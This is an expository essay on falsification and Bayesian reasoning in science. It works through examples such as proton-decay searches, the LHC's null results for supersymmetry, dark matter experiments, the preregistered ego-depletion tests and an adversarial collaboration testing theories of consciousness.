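Sober drops the priors as well. Under what he calls the Law of Likelihood, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. Newman's positive result favours tuberculosis over health by 997 to 2, however rare the disease is. This ratio measures the strength of the test's evidence, not the probability that he is ill. Sober insists that the meaning of a result depends on the alternative hypotheses. A healthy person has only a 0.002 chance of testing positive, but Newman's result would still favour health if the only alternative were a disease that produced a positive result with a probability of 0.001.

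Neither proposal gives much help to a scientist who has only one theory and increasingly suspects it is wrong. Under both, she has to wait until somebody states a rival. That may be unavoidable, but scientists often seem to know that a theory has serious problems well before a rival appears.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

Gelman and Shalizi are statisticians who use Bayesian methods but reject the usual philosophy behind them. Their main complaint is that updating only moves probability around within the set of models that someone has written down. Let $d(\theta)$ measure how much worse model $\theta$ predicts each observation, on average, than the true probabilities would, and let $d^*$ be the value for the best model in the set. After $n$ observations, under fairly general conditions,

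$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx P(\theta)\, e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)}$$

The formula contains only the gap between each model and the best one. If every model is terrible, $d^*$ is large, but it cancels, and the probability still concentrates on the least bad model. This is why the person who considered only "half of all ravens are black" and "no ravens are black" could stay certain of the first after seeing a thousand black ravens.

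Their solution is to check the winning model directly. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and checks whether the real data resemble them. A model on which half of all ravens are black would produce about 500 black ravens in each simulated thousand. The chance that it would produce a thousand black ravens is about one in $10^{301}$. The check shows that something is wrong without using any other hypothesis about ravens.

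Gelman's research with the political scientist Gary King on how American states redraw their electoral districts is a real case. They measured partisan bias, meaning how far the system over-represents one party for a given share of the vote. They began with a standard model, in which redrawing the districts shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. If that were right, a graph of each state's bias after an election against its bias before would show two parallel lines, one for states that had redrawn their districts and one for states that hadn't. The line for the states that hadn't was much steeper. In a new model that allowed the slopes to differ, the main effect of redistricting was to bring the bias closer to zero, not to help either party. In a blog post, Gelman says that the graph falsified the first model, and that he is happy to "find flaws in a model without needing a new model".

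Gelman and Shalizi consider this much closer to Popper than to Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists mostly work within a framework they don't question. Their approach also differs greatly from Popper's, because his scientist tests a theory that may be true, while they are certain from the start that their models are false. They say that with enough data they could reject any model in social science, so they test a model to learn *how* it fails.

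The checks also depend on rivals more than they seem to. A researcher has to choose which feature of the data to compare with the simulations, and in a large data set some feature will look odd if she searches long enough. Gelman and Shalizi recommend features that would reveal the errors most likely to spoil the conclusions, and choosing those requires at least a rough idea of what else might be true. The graph of the states was a good check because it would show unequal slopes if there were any.

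The psychologist Danielle Navarro, whose comments Gelman was answering, thought that comparing models better described her own field. Most models of recognition memory assumed that people make errors because learned items interfere with one another. Then researchers found cases in which list length seemed not to affect recognition. The existing models could fit this result only if two separate parameters happened to offset each other. A few psychologists suggested starting again from the idea that memories of earlier situations interfere with the present one. Navarro argued that merely rejecting the existing models would not have led anyone to try this. Her argument is good against a significance test that ends with a p-value, but weaker against Gelman's graph, which showed what the next model needed to include.

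The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, gives one Bayesian reply to their argument. He says that anyone willing to consider models outside the set should add them and calculate again. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list all the models that might be correct. The advice also has the odd consequence that a scientist's new theory can end up with a positive probability only if she had given it one before she thought of it.

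Another reply is to include a catch-all hypothesis and make a crude guess at its likelihood. Suppose the person with the ravens had given "something else" a probability of 0.001 and assumed that, under it, every number of black ravens from 0 to 1,000 was equally probable. A thousand black ravens would then have made her practically certain of "something else", without a separate check. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all can substantially change the other probabilities, but in this case those probabilities should change. The method works less well when the failure is marginal. For the penny that landed heads 5,098 times, a similar guess produced the disputed factor of 12, though a predictive check with a p-value of 0.05 would not be much more trustworthy.

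### Does rejection need a replacement?

Costa argues that Popper and the Bayesians agree more than people think, because Popper "repeatedly insisted" that rejecting a theory is meaningful only if there is a better rival. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* does not support this. In section 22, Popper requires only a corroborated falsifying hypothesis, which need not be a better theory. In his example, white ravens in the New York zoo would falsify "all ravens are black" without explaining the colour of any raven. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) also notes that for Popper the falsifying hypothesis does not have the same status as the theory under test, and only draws attention to the contradicting instances.

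In section 22, Popper comes closest to Costa's reading in a note he added for the English edition. He stresses "the urgency of replacing a falsified hypothesis by a better one" and says that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready, since most falsifying experiments are designed to decide between two. But urging scientists to replace a *falsified* hypothesis makes sense only if it can count as falsified before they replace it. Costa relies particularly on Popper's later books, including *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). That book opens with the 1953 lecture about Einstein and Adler, in which Popper calls a theory simply refuted if the effect it predicts is definitely absent, without asking for a successor.

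Lakatos held that scientists cannot falsify a theory before a better one has emerged, and that even a well-corroborated falsifying hypothesis is not enough. He required the better theory to account for the old theory's successes and to predict new facts, some of which turned out to be true. Kuhn held a similar view for a different reason. In Mayo's summary, he thought a scientist who rejects their framework without accepting another has dropped out of science.

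Lakatos requires a better theory before a failed one can be rejected, but Bayes' theorem does not. Costa writes that a model "is never rejected in isolation", which is true of a Bayes factor between two stated models. But the astronomer of 1968 could think the solar theory false with a probability of 0.75 without knowing what else made the Sun shine. She had to guess a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis that the theory was false, but she did not have to invent a better theory.

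The disagreement is partly about what it means to reject a theory. Someone can conclude that a theory is false without having a replacement, but she can't reasonably stop using it until she has one. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, physicists agree that general relativity and the Standard Model are both ultimately wrong, but they use both because they have nothing better.

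## Null results and theories with adjustable parameters

Astronomers gave up on Vulcan although no search had strictly contradicted it, since every search could have missed a small or dark enough planet. Physicists now have the same difficulty with several proposed particles. A *null result* is a search or measurement that does not find the effect looked for. If a theory leaves a particle's mass open, a null result usually excludes some masses and permits others, so the theory survives, though it can become much less probable.

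### Searching part of the range

Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to have left her keys at home or at work. If they are at home, she is 80 percent sure they are in the living room. She searches the living room thoroughly and doesn't find them. They could still be in another room, but she should now think it more likely that they are at work.

To work out how much more likely, let $p$ be the prior probability of a theory, and $f$ the fraction of that probability that lay in the range the search has excluded. If the theory is true, the search finds nothing with probability $1-f$. If the theory is false, there was nothing to find, so the probability is 1. The Bayes factor is therefore $1-f$, and the posterior is

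$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-f)}{1-pf}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.8$, the probability that the keys are at home falls to 0.17. The probability that they are in one of the other rooms at home rises from 0.1 to 0.17. She can reasonably search those rooms next, even though she is now less confident that the keys are at home.

The formula assumes a perfect search. If she had only a 90 percent chance of noticing keys that were in the living room, $f$ would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the answer would be 0.22.

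### How the answer depends on the prior

It was easy to say how likely the keys were to be in each room, but it is much harder to say how likely each possible mass of an unknown particle is. Suppose a physicist gives a probability of 0.5 to the existence of a particle with a mass between 0.1 and 100 TeV. (The TeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and 1 TeV is about a thousand times the mass of a proton.) A collider experiment then rules out every mass below 2 TeV.

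| How she spread her belief over the mass | Fraction below 2 TeV | Belief after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the mass | 0.019 | 0.495 |
| Evenly over the logarithm of the mass | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent of it below 2 TeV | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first prior puts about half of the probability above 50 TeV, even though it looks neutral, so a search up to 2 TeV hardly changes her belief. The second gives equal probability to the ranges 0.1–1, 1–10 and 10–100 TeV, which suits someone who doesn't know even the rough size of the mass. But its result depends on the upper limit of the range. If she had allowed masses up to 10,000 TeV, her belief would have fallen only to 0.43.

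The third prior belongs to someone who had a reason to expect a light particle, so the null result sharply lowers her confidence in the theory. All three answers follow from Bayes' theorem, so physicists who disagree about how serious a null result is may really disagree about why anyone expected the particle in that range.

### Proton decay

Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest one, minimal SU(5), in 1974. It implies that protons eventually decay, for example into a positron and a neutral pion. The calculations were uncertain, but most put the proton's average lifetime at no more than about $10^{31}$ years.

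Physicists can test such a long lifetime by watching a very large number of protons. In the early 1980s the Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven collaboration filled a chamber in an Ohio salt mine with 8,000 tonnes of water and lined it with sensors to detect the flash of light from a decay. If protons had a lifetime of $10^{31}$ years, about 24 of those in the inner 3,300 tonnes should have decayed in 80 days. The team found no decay into a positron and a pion, and in 1983 it set a lower limit of $6.5 \times 10^{31}$ years on the lifetime for that decay.

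Decay is random, so seeing no decays did not strictly contradict minimal SU(5). But if the model were true, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 160,000, even if the sensors had missed half of the decays. Physicists found no such decays in a Japanese tank either, so the result met Popper's requirement that a falsifying effect be reproducible. He could count the model as falsified, and physicists gave it up.

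The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since taken the search much further. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) covers data from 1996 to 2018, equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. If protons had the lifetime predicted by minimal SU(5), about 15,000 of them should have decayed in that water. The team instead set a lower limit of $2.4 \times 10^{34}$ years on the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. In April 2026 the collaboration published its first search for decays that produce two neutral pions, *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026). It found one candidate event for each of the two decays, about as many as atmospheric neutrinos would produce, and set lower limits of $7.2 \times 10^{33}$ and $4.5 \times 10^{33}$ years.

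Grand unification survived because other versions of it allow longer proton lifetimes. In these theories, very heavy particles cause the decay, and the proton's lifetime grows roughly with the fourth power of their mass. Between 1983 and 2020 the lower limit on the lifetime rose about 370-fold, but this raised the lowest permitted mass only about 4.4-fold. Suppose someone in 1983 gave grand unification a probability of 0.5 and spread it evenly over the logarithm of the mass, across four powers of ten above the lowest mass then permitted. The later searches would have excluded 16 percent of that range and lowered the probability of grand unification only to 0.46.

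### Why physicists expected superpartners

Supersymmetry is the proposal that every known kind of particle has a partner, usually much heavier, called a superpartner. Physicists had several reasons to like it. One came around 1990, when precise measurements showed that the strengths of the three forces become very nearly equal at a single energy if superpartners exist at around 1 TeV, whereas in minimal SU(5) they do not become equal at any single energy.

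Physicists expected light superpartners mainly because of *naturalness*. In the Standard Model, quantum effects contribute to the mass of the Higgs boson, and their contributions grow with the highest energy at which the theory holds. If it holds up to the energy where quantum gravity matters, these contributions must cancel to more than thirty digits to leave the observed mass of 0.125 TeV. Superpartners would supply matching contributions of the opposite sign. The part that fails to cancel grows roughly with the square of their masses, so if the masses double, the remaining terms must cancel about four times as precisely. As *Naturalness and the Status of Supersymmetry* (2013) explains, supersymmetry solves the problem only if the superpartners are not far above the energy scale of the weak force, around 0.1 TeV.

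This argument doesn't give an exact upper limit on the masses, because someone has to decide how delicate a coincidence to accept. *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) describes how Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used naturalness in 1988 to calculate upper bounds that experiments could test. In 1995, after the LEP collider at CERN had found no superpartners, Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño changed the requirement from "stable" to "not unusually unstable", which raised the bounds above what LEP had excluded.

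By the late 1990s an upgraded LEP had still found no evidence of supersymmetry. *Natural ranges of supersymmetric signals* called this a serious problem for all conventional supersymmetric models, but gave the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction, "very favourable odds of discovering supersymmetry".

### What the LHC excluded

If superpartners exist and are light enough, some proton collisions at the LHC should produce them in pairs. In the most-studied models, each quickly decays into ordinary particles and the lightest superpartner, which escapes unseen. Physicists therefore look for collisions in which some momentum seems to be missing. They have found no significant excess of such collisions over what the Standard Model predicts.

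*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reviews results from CMS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors. In representative models, the searches excluded gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, with masses up to 2.35 TeV, and partners of the top quark up to 1.45 TeV. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025) added data from 2022 and 2023 from the other detector, ATLAS. This search looked for collisions that produced tau leptons, and it excluded gluinos up to 2.25 TeV and partners of quarks up to 1.7 TeV.

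These limits come from simplified models in which only a few superpartners matter and they decay in specified ways. If the lightest superpartner is nearly as heavy as the gluino, for example, little energy is left over for detectable particles, and a gluino well below 2 TeV could go unnoticed. The lightest superpartner might also decay, which would remove most of the missing momentum. In *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (2026), ATLAS reanalysed thirteen searches to test this possibility. For gluinos that decay into the lighter quarks, the limit varied between 1.6 and 2.5 TeV, depending on the strength of the interaction that allows the lightest superpartner to decay. For gluinos that mostly produce top quarks, the limit was at least 1.8 TeV at every strength. Allowing the lightest superpartner to decay therefore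 makes less difference to the limits than one might have expected.

### A Bayesian estimate of the damage

Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012), in *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, calculated how much the evidence should have lowered belief in one popular version of supersymmetry. The constrained model has four adjustable numbers and a choice of sign, while more general versions have a hundred or so parameters. They considered only values below 2 TeV for its two basic mass parameters, and compared the model with the Standard Model plus some unspecified dark matter.

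They apply the formula for the keys to more parameters. They point out that if new data exclude part of a model's range and fit the rest equally well, the marginal likelihood is multiplied by the fraction that survives. They did the calculation with two priors, one that is even over the logarithms of the masses and a "natural" one that penalises delicate cancellations. The table shows the factor by which each set of results lowered the odds on the constrained model.

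| Evidence | Logarithmic prior | Natural prior |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs searches at LEP, and an early dark matter search | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| Direct searches for superpartners at the LHC, 2011 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First signs of the Higgs boson at the LHC, 2012 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| All together | 185 | 197 |

The searches for superpartners did the least damage to the constrained model. Most of the damage came from the Higgs boson, which is heavier than the model easily allows if superpartners are light. The Standard Model did not predict the Higgs mass exactly either, and lost a factor of 33 when the LHC results came in, but the constrained model lost about 200. In an example from Balázs and colleagues, someone who began at 50 to 1 in favour of the constrained model should have ended at about 4 to 1 against it.

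The total depends heavily on the gap then found between the measured and calculated magnetism of the muon, which light superpartners could have explained. Including this gap in the analysis concentrated the model's probability on the low masses that the Higgs results then excluded. When Balázs and colleagues left it out, the total fell from about 200 to 8 with the logarithmic prior and 26 with the natural one, and they thought even these figures were probably too high. Because the gap almost disappeared in 2025, the smaller factors now seem the better estimate of what the 2012 data showed.

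Later searches have used far more data and excluded much heavier superpartners, so a current estimate would count more strongly against superpartners in the same mass range. Neither estimate applies to superpartners at 50 TeV, because the calculation does not include them.

### Searches for dark matter

The lightest superpartner was also a leading candidate for dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. Astronomers infer dark matter's existence from its gravity. Many physicists have expected it to consist of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, because such particles could have survived from the early universe in about the right quantity.

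The most sensitive search for heavy WIMPs is LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), in the same South Dakota mine where Davis counted argon atoms. A WIMP that struck a nucleus in its seven tonnes of liquid xenon would cause a flash of light and knock some electrons loose. An electric field would pull the electrons up into a layer of gas, where they would cause a second flash. The relative sizes of the flashes show whether a particle hit a nucleus, as a WIMP would, or an electron, as most radiation from natural radioactivity does. The team also has fake signals added to its data and learns which ones are fake only after settling the analysis, so that nobody can adjust it to get a preferred result.

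*Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports no excess over the expected background in 280 days of data. Its upper limit on the cross-section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a WIMP, is $2.1 \times 10^{-48}$ square centimetres for a WIMP of 36 GeV. The DEAP-3600 detector in Canada uses liquid argon instead of xenon, so a fault peculiar to xenon would not affect it. *Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026) also reports only an upper limit, a much weaker one of $3.4 \times 10^{-45}$ square centimetres for a WIMP of 100 GeV.

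In December 2025 LZ reported a search for lighter particles, between 3 and 9 GeV. In *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering*, Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2025) found 19 events. They had expected about 27, give or take 7 to 10, without any dark matter. Most of the expected events were from the Sun's boron-8 neutrinos, the kind that accounted for most of Bahcall's prediction. The data showed evidence of these neutrinos at 4.5 standard deviations, which makes the null result for dark matter more convincing because it shows that the detector can register such faint signals. But the neutrinos' signal looks almost exactly like that of a 5.5 GeV WIMP, so they will make further searches in that range harder.

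On 1 September 2026 LZ (2026) announced a single event at 248 keV, where it expected very little background, so the latest result is not a plain null result. The team had already searched the same data for the simplest kinds of WIMP and was now testing models that predict more energetic collisions. The event's significance is 3.4 standard deviations for the best-fitting model, but it falls to 2.6 after allowing for the number of models tested. LZ's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

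Brown University's announcement, *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), explains 2.6 standard deviations as a 0.5 percent chance that known backgrounds could account for the event. This treats a p-value as the probability that the event is background. Telescoper (2026) points out in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* that even if an event is unlikely to be background, it doesn't follow that it is likely to be a WIMP.

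Physicists quickly proposed explanations, including a superpartner called the higgsino, and others looked for evidence against them. *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaven* (Bose, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers particles that bounce off nuclei without changing their own state. The Sun would capture such particles, and if they annihilate one another there, neutrino detectors should register the products. Limits from those detectors rule out large ranges of the masses that would explain the event.

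Null results in these searches are evidence against WIMPs but not against dark matter, because they don't affect the gravitational evidence for it. They cannot rule out WIMPs entirely, because the cross-section could always be smaller. According to *LZ Low-Mass Dark Matter and 8B Solar Neutrino Results* (Gaitskell, Kravitz and colleagues, 2025), the sensitivity of such searches has doubled about every year and a half. If a prior is uniform over the logarithm of the cross-section, each doubling excludes an equal share of the original range. LZ plans to have 1,000 days of data by the end of 2027.

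### Have supporters moved the range?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Screams for Explanation* (2018) that many physicists expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs boson because they believed in naturalness. She thinks this belief also led to dozens of searches for WIMPs, proton decay and other effects, which cost billions of dollars. In her view, null results from these searches do little to help physicists find a better theory, so they produce more theories of the same kind and search for evidence of those.

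The complaint that supporters keep moving the range has some basis. The bounds went up in 1995, after LEP's null results. *Natural ranges of supersymmetric signals* admits that its authors knew of no model that really predicted superpartners heavier than the Z boson (0.09 TeV), and of many that predicted lighter ones. *Implications of SUSY Searches for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2015) considered the LHC's first null results only "moderately constraining" and said that the second run should be "far more decisive", and that run also found no superpartners.

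Defenders reply that supersymmetry itself never implied a particular mass. Nathaniel Craig, in *The State of Supersymmetry after Run I of the LHC* (2013), says that physicists had based their expectations on "parsimony and naturalness", which were perhaps the wrong foundations. He concludes that they were mostly wrong about how supersymmetry would appear, but he does not rule it out. Some physicists had also given up naturalness before the LHC started, so its results can't have prompted them to move the mass range. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) cites proposals by James Wells from 2003 and 2004 in which many superpartners have masses around 1,000 TeV.

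Both sides have a point, and an example with invented numbers may help to separate the two points. Suppose a physicist gives supersymmetry a prior probability of 0.5, made up of 0.35 for natural versions and 0.15 for unnatural ones. She thinks the LHC had a 90 percent chance of finding superpartners if a natural version is true, and a 5 percent chance if an unnatural one is. After the null results, the probability of natural supersymmetry falls from 0.35 to 0.05, while that of unnatural supersymmetry rises from 0.15 to 0.21. The probability of supersymmetry as a whole falls from 0.5 to 0.26.

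Her final belief depends mainly on the 0.15 she gave the unnatural versions. If she had believed in supersymmetry almost entirely because of naturalness, and had given those versions only 0.02, her total would have fallen to 0.12. A defender can therefore reasonably turn to heavier superpartners, but needs a reason other than naturalness why they were plausible before the LHC's results. Supersymmetry can still provide a dark matter candidate and help unify the forces, though some of the heavier versions do this less well.

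The defender also has to keep lowering her confidence. If she says before each new search that it has an even chance of finding superpartners, assuming they exist, each null result should halve her odds that they do. If she starts with a probability of 0.5, it should fall to about 0.03 after five null results.

### What Popper could say about the model, the family and the reason

Popper's account works best for a definite model. Minimal SU(5) ruled out proton lifetimes that experimenters could test, and it failed the test. Popper could say the same of a supersymmetric model with a 1 TeV gluino and specified decays. A defender who raised the gluino's mass to 3 TeV would be proposing a new system, and Popper would ask whether it is more testable than the old one. It usually isn't, since the lighter gluino was within reach of the experiment and the heavier one may not be.

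Supersymmetry is a family of models. Their shared claim that superpartners exist at *some* mass, with no upper limit, is like "there are white ravens somewhere" in that no search could contradict it. Popper would not count this claim as scientific until it is made specific enough to test. He could say that it has gained no corroboration from the LHC, but not that it is worse off than before the LHC started, because it was unfalsifiable then too and had no corroboration to lose. Lakatos can say more, since he considers a programme degenerating if its only response to each null result is to raise the predicted masses. A Bayesian can calculate how much the null results lower the probability of supersymmetry, but the answer depends on a prior over the masses that other physicists may not share.

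Naturalness is a reason for expecting superpartners at low masses, not a model or a family of models. Fowlie (2015), in *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem*, argues that null results cannot count against it because it is part of Bayesian logic, not a scientific theory. On his view, a theory that needs a delicate cancellation makes the observed Higgs mass improbable whatever the LHC finds. He is right that no experiment can refute the probability calculus, but calling a cancellation improbable requires a prior over the parameters, which the calculus does not supply. Physicists chose priors that favoured light superpartners, and a physicist who was unsure of those priors should trust them less after the null results.

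*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) treats the expectation of new particles as reasonable but fallible, and the LHC's null result as an ordinary scientific disappointment. It sees the later talk of a "crisis" as a sign that physicists had trusted naturalness more than the argument for it justified. Popper could accept most of this. He thought untestable ideas, such as the ancient belief in atoms, had sometimes helped scientists find testable theories, and he could regard naturalness as such an idea. If so, physicists can criticise it for leading them to expect particles that did not appear, but they can't falsify it.

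## Agreeing in advance what will count as failure

Before the LHC started, supporters of supersymmetry had not agreed how heavy superpartners could be before they would give up the natural versions of the theory, so when the searches found nothing, they could still choose a limit that suited them. Popper wanted scientists to set such limits before testing a theory. Discussing the followers of Freud and Adler in a note to his 1953 lecture, he wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". His rules against making excuses for a theory serve the same purpose, and Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, lists them as a requirement separate from falsifiability.

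A Bayesian has a different reason for settling things early, which is that people who know the result may not estimate the likelihood fairly. Bayes' theorem itself works the same way whenever the likelihood is written down. The chemist gave her failed test a probability of 0.05 if her theory was true, and her belief fell from 0.7 to 0.16. If she had not written down the 0.05, she might have decided after the failure that samples are often impure and that 0.4 was more accurate. Her belief would then have fallen only to 0.61. She should take impurities into account if she has examined the sample and found them, because that is new evidence. But if she has only thought harder because she disliked the result, she has let it bias her estimate of the likelihood.

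A *preregistration* makes this harder to do unnoticed. It is a dated document in which researchers record their predictions, methods and planned analysis before they see the data.

### Predictions that are too easy to pass

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist who admired Popper, thought that most theories in his field never faced a serious test. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in "soft" psychology are seldom refuted or corroborated, and fade away when people lose interest. He partly blamed significance tests, and called supporting theories merely by rejecting a hypothesis of no effect "a terrible mistake".

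A typical theory in psychology predicts only the direction of a difference, such as that anxious students will do worse in exams than calm ones. To test it, the researcher tries to reject the hypothesis that there is no difference at all. Meehl thought that hypothesis was almost always false, because nearly everything in psychology is related to nearly everything else, at least slightly. With enough students, she will find some difference, and even a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction. Larger samples therefore make the test easier to pass. In physics, where a theory often predicts a number, better measurements make the test harder.

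In Bayesian terms, a correct directional prediction can at most double the odds on a theory if its rivals gave that direction a probability of 0.5. If the theory gave it a probability of 0.95, a clear result in the other direction should change the odds more, dividing them by ten. But many psychology studies are small, so a defender of the theory can say there were too few participants to show the effect.

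Meehl compared two weather predictions. A theory of climate that predicts some rain in April impresses nobody. If the theory names the seven days in April on which it will rain, and it rains on exactly those days, people should take notice, because there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty.

Meehl also used risk to decide whether a theory is worth saving after a failed prediction. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), an online summary of his 1990 paper of the same name, he thought it was if the theory had earlier made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. He thought scientists should then change only the theory's auxiliary parts, in a way that follows from its core and leads to something new. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes this approach as combining Popper's falsificationism with Lakatos's idea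 of progress, and judging a theory by its track record.

The advice makes sense in Bayesian terms. Suppose two theories start at even odds. The first correctly predicts a value that had only a one-in-thirty chance of occurring if the theory was false, so its odds rise to 30:1. The second correctly predicts only a direction, which had an even chance of being right if the theory was false, so its odds rise to 2:1. Each theory then fails a test that divides its odds by ten. The first still has a probability of 0.75, while the second has fallen to 0.17. Somebody who amends the first theory is therefore protecting one that is probably right, though she can't work out from these odds which part to amend.

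### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control should do worse at the next task that needs it. They called this *ego depletion*, and it became one of the best-known ideas in psychology. Researchers measure the size of the effect with $d$, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the published studies and got a $d$ of 0.62. In 2016 Hagger led a new test in many laboratories, all using the same procedure, and got 0.04.

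Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, his collaborator on the theory, objected that few earlier studies had used that procedure. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* grants that they had a point but doubts that they would have questioned the procedure if the result had been positive. Hagger and a colleague published a rebuttal. The dispute was hard to resolve because the objection might have been correct even if its timing was suspicious.

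Vohs then organised her own test, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The team asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them before any data came in. In one version, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text, some crossing out every one and others following awkward rules, and then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible to trace. In the other, people wrote a story, some of them without using the letters A and N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. Somebody outside the field switched the labels on the data columns, so the analysts could not tell at first which scores mattered.

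Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of $d$ = 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. People given the harder first task rated its effort at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 among those given the easier one, so a defender of depletion cannot easily say that the task demanded too little. Vohs and colleagues had registered in advance that they would conclude from such a result that depletion is "not as reliable or robust as previously assumed".

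Their Bayes factor was 4.4 in favour of no effect. To calculate it, they had to say in advance how large the effect would be if it existed. The prior they registered was a bell curve centred on 0.30, roughly midway between 0.62 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and no negative values. The table shows roughly what other priors would have given. It treats the whole project as one measurement of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.04. Calculated this way, the registered prior gives a Bayes factor of 4.3, close to the published 4.4.

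| Expected effect if depletion is real | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0.62 ± 0.15, as in the 2010 review | 850 in favour of no effect |
| 0.30 ± 0.15, as registered | 4.3 in favour of no effect |
| 0.10 ± 0.05 | 1.6 in favour of depletion |

Somebody who saw the data first could have picked the last row and reported weak support for the theory. Registration ruled that out, but registering an expected effect of 0.30 didn't make that expectation right. The project refuted fairly decisively the large effect in the older literature. A small effect remains possible, and another project with many laboratories, published by Junhua Dang and colleagues in 2021, found one of 0.10. Someone who gave the registered hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and no effect 0.1, should still give the hypothesis 0.67 after the factor of 4.4 in favor of no effect.

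The registered rules excluded 30 percent of the participants, more than Vohs and colleagues had expected, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using their phones. When they included everyone, the effect was statistically significant ($d$ = 0.08), but the Bayes factor favoured neither side. They treated this result as exploratory and said that confidence in it should stay low until someone replicates it. They also conceded that other tasks might have shown a stronger effect. That defence will always be available, but it was weaker in 2021 than in 2016 because supporters of the theory had helped to choose the tasks.

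### Two theories of consciousness

An *adversarial collaboration* goes further by requiring rivals to agree on the test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began the practice in 2001. The largest example so far tests two theories of how experience arises from the brain. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the cortex. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that we become conscious of something when the brain "ignites" and broadcasts the information widely. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

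The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with researchers who favoured neither. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Nature, 2025). The theories' supporters helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing, but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

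The experiment had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared in different orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a surprise memory test to check that people consciously saw the images even when they didn't need to attend to them.

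| Prediction about | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | At the back; adding prefrontal signals should not improve the decoding. Passed | In the prefrontal cortex too. Held for the kind of image, mostly failed for its orientation |
| How the brain maintains it | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. Passed, though not for orientation | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes. The second was missing |
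| Which areas synchronise | Lasting synchrony among visual areas at the back. Failed | Brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas. Failed on the registered measure, held on another |

The missing second burst is the worst result for the workspace theory. When the image vanishes, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern. The analysis could detect such a pattern, because it found one at ten electrodes in visual areas. The prefrontal cortex had also responded strongly when the same images appeared. An exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came after 0.15 seconds, whereas the theory had predicted 0.3 to 0.5.

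The worst result for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony. The electrodes showed only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted. A defender has a better excuse here because, as Ferrante and colleagues themselves note, only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The magnetic recordings did not show the predicted synchrony either, though they locate signals less precisely than electrodes do.

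The consortium registered one measure of synchrony, based on the timing of brain waves, and both theories' predictions failed on it. Because noise easily disturbs that measure, the consortium then tried another, based on the strength of the waves. The second result matched the workspace theory's prediction but again contradicted its rival's. Trying the second measure was sensible, but nobody had agreed to it beforehand, so its result deserves less weight than the registered failure.

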